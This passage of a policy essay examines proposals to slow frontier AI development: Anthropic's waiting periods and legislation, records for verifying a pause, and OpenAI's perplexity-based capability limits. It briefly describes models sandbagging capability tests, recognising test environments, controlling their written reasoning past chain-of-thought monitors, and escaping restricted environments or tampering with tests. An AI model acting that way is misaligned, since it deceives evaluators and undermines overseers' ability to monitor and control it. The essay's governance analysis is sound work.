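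The purpose of the wait is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to improve the next generation of models. It gives human researchers time to study a new model before it influences the next one. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. In the passage that Lifland quotes, he places routine help, such as writing code to filter data, at one end, and models that build their successors with no human involvement or understanding at the other. He thinks the second extreme may soon be possible and would be dangerous.

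He wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. The law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities" and also exempt safety work.

How much either wait restricts research depends on how often new models arrive. If training ended every 49 days, the median gap between releases that R&D World reported, then:

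- a 14-day wait would keep researchers off the newest model for 14 days out of every 49, or 29 per cent of the time
- a 60-day wait would keep them at least one model behind at all times, and two behind for 11 days out of every 49
- a 90-day wait would keep them two models behind for 41 days out of every 49

Lifland considers the waits more important than the pretraining delay because they would apply repeatedly. In his project's model, a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The legal wait would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He calls the assumptions for the legal wait generous because it begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The results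 vary widely around the median.

Amodei does not promise to cover every incremental improvement. A developer could release four updates, each only slightly better than the last, and argue that none had significantly greater capabilities. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each update with the newest model that had completed its wait, so that small gains would add up.

The starting point matters more for a two-week wait than for a three-month one. Suppose a company always tests a new model for ten days before its staff may use it. A 14-day wait that starts when training ends then adds only four days of delay. If the wait instead started when the company approved the model for internal use, it would add all 14 days.

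The safety exemption has the same weakness that Casper and colleagues recognised in their own exemption. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capabilities work and safety work. A new model might spend its first two weeks designing better training environments for alignment, and its successor might become more capable by training in them. The company could let the model do safety research immediately but keep the resulting code and data out of any other model's training until the two weeks were over. This would be better than banning safety research during those weeks, when researchers most need to examine the model.

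Like the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, neither wait limits the compute used for research.

### Limiting compute or capability by law

Amodei's proposed law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, the waiting period, and a general limit on the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model, when they start using it internally, and before they sell it. The government could block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that posed an unacceptable risk.

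He considers two approaches to a general limit on pace. A law could restrict the compute that companies devote to capabilities, as the AI Futures Project's limits on shares would. Or it could set capability thresholds and stop a company from training or deploying a model beyond one until its safety and security had improved to match. He prefers thresholds, which an agency would set, and Diario TI notes that he proposes no values for them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that he welcomed OpenAI's proposal as a step towards a common measure, because it would base a capability limit partly on prediction error.

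Under such thresholds, a company could use any amount of compute and build models of any capability, as long as its safeguards kept up. The law would make progress conditional but would not by itself reduce compute or capabilities. This fits Amodei's belief that careful development can make the risks very small. Lifland disagrees. He thinks reaching a very low risk will take many years of slower progress, and so probably an agreement with China, and his project favours caps on research compute for now. He also expects disputed judgement calls whenever a government decides whether to block a model, because the science of risk assessment is immature.

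Capability thresholds limit capability directly, so better algorithms don't loosen them. But an agency has no model to test before a training run starts, so it would have to block the run based on a forecast, or test the model during training and stop the run then.

### What outsiders could see

Tech Trenches asks, "How would anyone outside Anthropic know the pause happened?" It correctly notes that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day that pretraining starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The news of OpenAI's restart came late, which shows that the problem is not limited to Anthropic.

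Amodei's answer is partly that the delay is a serious competitive setback. He calls six weeks very substantial, because a few months at most usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. OpenAI likewise says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. A company has little reason to give up a lead for publicity, but this makes a delay credible only if the company really loses ground, and outsiders cannot judge that without knowing what it did with its chips during the delay. Anthropic's share price is not good evidence either way. It rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index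 funds to buy.

Legal liability is a better answer. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and therefore believes that Anthropic did move something. That liability covers only what the prospectus says, though. Investors could sue over a delay that never happened, but they would struggle to show that a delay of "more than a month" should have involved less research.

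Embedded evaluators with an employee's access could answer the question directly by reading the planning documents and seeing whether a run had begun. Amodei says that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. METR has already reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed its staff to estimate how fast the models are improving. However, thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

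Commenters on StanislavKrym's post added that an employee would probably expose a sham, and that Anthropic would be foolish to lose so much trust for so small a gain. The evidence makes it likely that Anthropic did postpone the run, but gives very little indication of whether the company did less work.

### Records for a checkable pause

An evaluator who wanted to establish both points would need:

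- the planned start date, number of chips and total FLOP of the run, which the company submits before it considers any delay
- the models or runs that must stop, with a FLOP limit on any research that may continue
- the chip-hours used for each kind of work before, during and after the pause
- a digital fingerprint of each paused model's parameters at the start and at the end
- the condition for restarting, the person who decides that the company has met it, and the restart date, which the company publishes the same day

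The evaluator would also have to judge whether the plan was realistic, for instance by checking whether the chips and data would have been ready. Otherwise a company could submit a date it could not meet and later present the delay as restraint.

Chip-hour records would show whether a pause reduced anything. A cluster of 100,000 chips has about 101 million chip-hours available in six weeks. If the company used 90 million of them for post-training, it mostly changed the order of its work. Records from the following months would show whether it then caught up by using a larger cluster. Matching fingerprints would show that one copy of the model did not change, but the company could have trained another copy, and only the chip-hours would reveal that.

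Amodei's own proposals would supply part of this. If companies had to complete a risk assessment each time they began training a frontier model, and send it to an agency that day, the start of pretraining would have an official date. The companies would not have to reveal their plans to competitors, because an evaluator could keep the detailed records confidential and publish only the length of the delay and the change in total chip-hours.

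## A limit on capability itself: OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Eight days before Amodei's essay called for capability thresholds, OpenAI suggested a way to measure them. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". No developer would pass a limit until researchers could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Perplexity falls as a model gets better at predicting text, so a perplexity limit would be a minimum score. Developers could use any amount of compute as long as none of their models scored below that minimum.

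Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the proposal and linked it to September's White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on safety standards, but nobody has made a commitment so far. Pachocki named no first limit or starting date, as Mint notes. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), neither the essay nor TechCrunch's report on it described any other developer as agreeing.

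### Reading the score

To measure perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a text it has not seen and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The log-perplexity, also called the loss, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

where N is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability the model gave to the correct token at position i. Perplexity itself is e^L.

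Suppose a model gave the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, which has a natural logarithm of −2.30. Dividing by the number of tokens and changing the sign gives a log-perplexity of 0.77, and exponentiating that gives a perplexity of about 2.15. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens.

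OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities, averaged per token. The essay's main text doesn't give the logarithm's base. Researchers normally use natural logarithms for this measure, as this section does. In base 2, the example would score 1.11. An agreement would need to specify the base, because a limit of 0.70 in base 2 equals 0.49 in natural logarithms, so models could become much stronger before reaching it.

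Assuming natural logarithms, the essay's figures work out as follows. The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Average probability | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
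| About 0.76 (a recent model) | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% | Unknown |

The step from 0.76 to the expected range is no larger than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

All these scores measure how well the models predict OpenAI's own code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test data as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this data because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He concedes that code is a poor test of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. OpenAI also admits that the sample is small. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the measurement may have distorted the shape of the curve, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

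### Why measure prediction

Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later methods, such as reinforcement learning, draw them out. Ordinary tests go out of date. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, but they could still get better at predicting text. A limit on prediction would also cover abilities that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when the model at about 0.76 began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks a similar burst of discoveries could come in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that safety research would keep up.

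Like other limits on capability, this one would not loosen as algorithms improved, whether people or AI systems made the improvements. That is a considerable advantage if compute has become a poor guide to which models are leading. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on figures the company disclosed in December. Most would therefore be below California's threshold.

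A developer can also follow the loss while a model is training and forecast it from smaller runs. The forecast would help an agency decide whether a run may start. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on.

The link between the score and particular abilities is much less certain. Mowshowitz accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematics results but points out that the models were improving in many ways at once, so the lower loss may not have caused the results. Pachocki says that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and he can't say what will appear at 0.70. A limit there would be a reasonable precaution if one expects surprises, but no known danger begins at that score.

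### More capable models with the same score

A perplexity test scores a model's predictions of a text one token at a time, without letting the model write a thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to him on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit. He published Anthropic's loss curve and compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

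| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model on this index. If OpenAI had promised in 2023 never to go below 0.90, it could still have released o1 and o3. The identical figures for GPT-4o and o1 also fit Epoch AI's guess that the two share a base model.

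Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's curve barely moved for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and began to fall steeply only with GPT-5.3. OpenAI's progress in those years came mostly from post-training and reasoning, so a limit on loss would not have restricted it.

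Kaplan also expects that if such a limit stops companies from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acquiring aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). In the company's automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, models with larger bases did better. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67. These results only weakly support Kaplan's view, as he partly admits, because more capable models are also better at noticing when someone is testing them.

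A base model's score also can't distinguish its variants, so Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have a single score between them.

### Tokens and test data

A per-token score depends on how the text is divided into tokens, and companies divide it differently. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, warns that changing a model's vocabulary alone can lower its perplexity. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 400-byte text equally well, each with a total loss of 80. One company divides the text into 100 tokens and reports a loss of 0.80 per token. The other divides it into 125 and reports 0.64. If the rule prohibited a loss below 0.70 per token, the second company would have broken it, even though its model is no better than the first company's.

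Something like this separates the two leading companies. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, as Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out, so a simple comparison would put its models much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. It is easy. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested reporting bits per byte:

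$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L \times N}{B \ln 2}$$

where B is the length of the text in bytes. Both models in the example then score 0.29. This also removes a way round the limit, because a company could otherwise switch to longer tokens and report a higher loss per token for the same quality of prediction.

The test data would be harder to agree on. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's code. The model scored 0.819, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and the scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser as OpenAI. Suleyman called this access a special case. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's curve uses the company's own data and units, so readers can compare its shape, but not its height, with OpenAI's curve.

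Even if everyone had access to it, OpenAI's code might not be a fair test. OpenAI's models may have learned the company's coding habits from its other code, which would give them lower perplexity than equally capable models from elsewhere. A rival's model would then appear further from the limit than it was. An outside evaluator could collect several kinds of private text and keep them from all developers. It would have to replace the texts occasionally and test some older models on both the old and new texts to keep scores comparable.

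### Deliberately bad scores

Research teams have spent years trying to lower perplexity, but a limit would give a team close to it a reason to raise perplexity instead. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily do this while hardly harming the abilities it cares about, and Kaplan agrees that the developer would lose almost nothing. Davidmanheim considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives, but accepts that a developer could trivially sabotage its score on a particular dataset.

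The simplest trick would be to make the model less confident. If the probabilities in the three-token example fell from 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to 0.45, 0.22 and 0.7, the log-perplexity would rise from 0.77 to 0.89, even though the model could still rank every possible token in the same order. An evaluator with access to the model could undo this by rescaling its probabilities to minimize loss.

Withheld data would be harder to correct for. Since the present test consists of code, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it later, so that the base model scores badly but the finished model programs well. A developer could also stop pretraining at 0.71, just short of a limit of 0.70, and continue training on the same kind of text under another name. Pachocki concedes that new methods can blur the line between stages. The limit would therefore have to apply to the lowest score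 among all saved copies of a model, including those from post-training.

A low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If the example model raised the probability it gives the third token from 0.8 to 0.95, its log-perplexity would fall to 0.71, even though its first choice at every position would stay the same.

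Pachocki raises another difficulty with deciding where to set later limits. No model can reach zero loss, because some text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23 per cent of the avoidable loss if the minimum is 0.50, but 55 per cent if it is 0.65. Limits set at equal intervals of loss might therefore allow larger and larger jumps in ability.

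### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a limit

A capability index would measure the gains from reasoning that perplexity misses. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also lets researchers compare models evaluated on different tests. Kaplan wants developers to track a measure like this alongside loss. He would add tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

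Index scores are estimates with a margin of error, however. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with a range from 151.54 to 158.38. If the limit were 155, the model would be within it at the central estimate but over it at the top of the range. A cautious agreement would use the top of the range, which would also give developers a reason to submit to more tests, since further results should narrow the range.

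Scores can also change after a model is released. The index estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together, so adding or removing a test can change the scores of much older models. The method can change too. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a new statistical approach that gives better-justified margins and allows direct comparisons between models. This helps research but complicates a promise to stay under a limit. After an update, a model that had scored 154 under a limit of 155 could score 156, and another could drop from above the limit to below it, though neither model had changed. The parties could fix the tests and the method for the life of each limit, but not for long, because the best models would eventually answer nearly every question correctly and their scores would stop rising.

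Deliberate underperformance would be a greater risk with capability scores than with perplexity, because they depend so much on how the test is run. A developer could give the model less time to reason, withhold its tools, or train it to fail certain kinds of question. The model might also underperform without being told to. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models are getting better at recognising artificial test environments, and may then change their behaviour. Its evidence comes from alignment tests, but a model that can recognise one kind of test can probably recognise another. An outside evaluator should therefore test the variant with the fewest safeguards, allow as much inference as any customer or employee can use, and do some further training to see whether the score jumps.

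An index also can't replace loss before a run, since there is no finished model to test. Using both is sensible, but the wording matters as much as it did in the first American chip rule, which covered only chips that exceeded both of two limits. Suppose an agreement sets a minimum loss of 0.89 and a maximum score of 140 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 breaks only the loss limit, and o3 breaks only the index limit, so a rule that applied only when a model broke both would stop neither. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" leaves open whether breaking one limit would be enough.

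### Anthropic's fourfold trigger

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety framework, required the company to repeat its full assessment of dangerous capabilities once a model had four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully assessed. Doubling the compute and using methods twice as efficient would reach that threshold. Several smaller increases would also add up, because the comparison was with the last fully assessed model. Reaching the threshold required new tests but not a halt, so a developer could increase effective compute fourfold any number of times if it passed the tests each time.

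Effective compute can miss the same capability gains that perplexity misses. If a developer estimates it from loss, two models with the same loss have the same effective compute, however each was trained. GPT-4o and o1 would then have counted as equal, and the fourfold trigger would not have required a new assessment of o1. Anthropic's second trigger, meant for such cases, required new tests after six months of gains from fine-tuning and similar methods. Six months is a long time for this purpose, because OpenAI announced o1 only four months after GPT-4o.

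Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It relies on Risk Reports, which assess the dangers from the company's models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which describe its plans to reduce them. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A written assessment can account for inference, tools and differences between variants, which a single ratio leaves out. But it depends on the company's judgement, and an outsider can no longer point to a fourfold rise and say that an assessment is overdue.

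### When the limit could rise

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, returned to the subject on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei published his essay. They proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) describes their statement as offering two safety principles for the whole industry, and quotes users who suspected both companies of wanting protection from competitors. A common limit would not obviously give OpenAI that protection, because it would bind the most advanced developer first. Microsoft, at 0.819, would have more room to improve than OpenAI, at 0.76.

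Perplexity would be an odd unit for a limit defined by human ability. It ranks models against one another, and the parties couldn't tell from a score of 0.70 how far a model is ahead of a programmer. They would need tests that people also take, which would bring back the problems of an index.

They would also have to agree on when a limit may rise, and "a successor to CoT monitors" is too vague to settle that. Kaplan accepts that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked. He still thinks developers can catch specific misbehaviour, such as escaping a restricted environment or tampering with a test, if they strengthen separate monitoring models as their main models grow. One company could therefore say the milestone had been met while another thought the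 problem was unsolved. A more precise milestone might require a monitor to catch a stated share of the sabotage attempts that outside testers had planted, in models at least as strong as those the next limit would allow.

Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone can produce strong evidence, now or soon, that it is safe to continue. If he is right, developers would face either an indefinite halt in pretraining progress or constant pressure to accept a weaker milestone. He prefers caps on research compute because, under a limit on finished models, researchers would keep finding better methods while they waited. A company held at a score of 0.71 could learn to reach it with a tenth of the compute and save the rest until the limit rose. Pachocki does want a series of limits rather than one, but the next would have to be in force before developers could pass the first. Otherwise, they could use everything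 they had learned in a single run.
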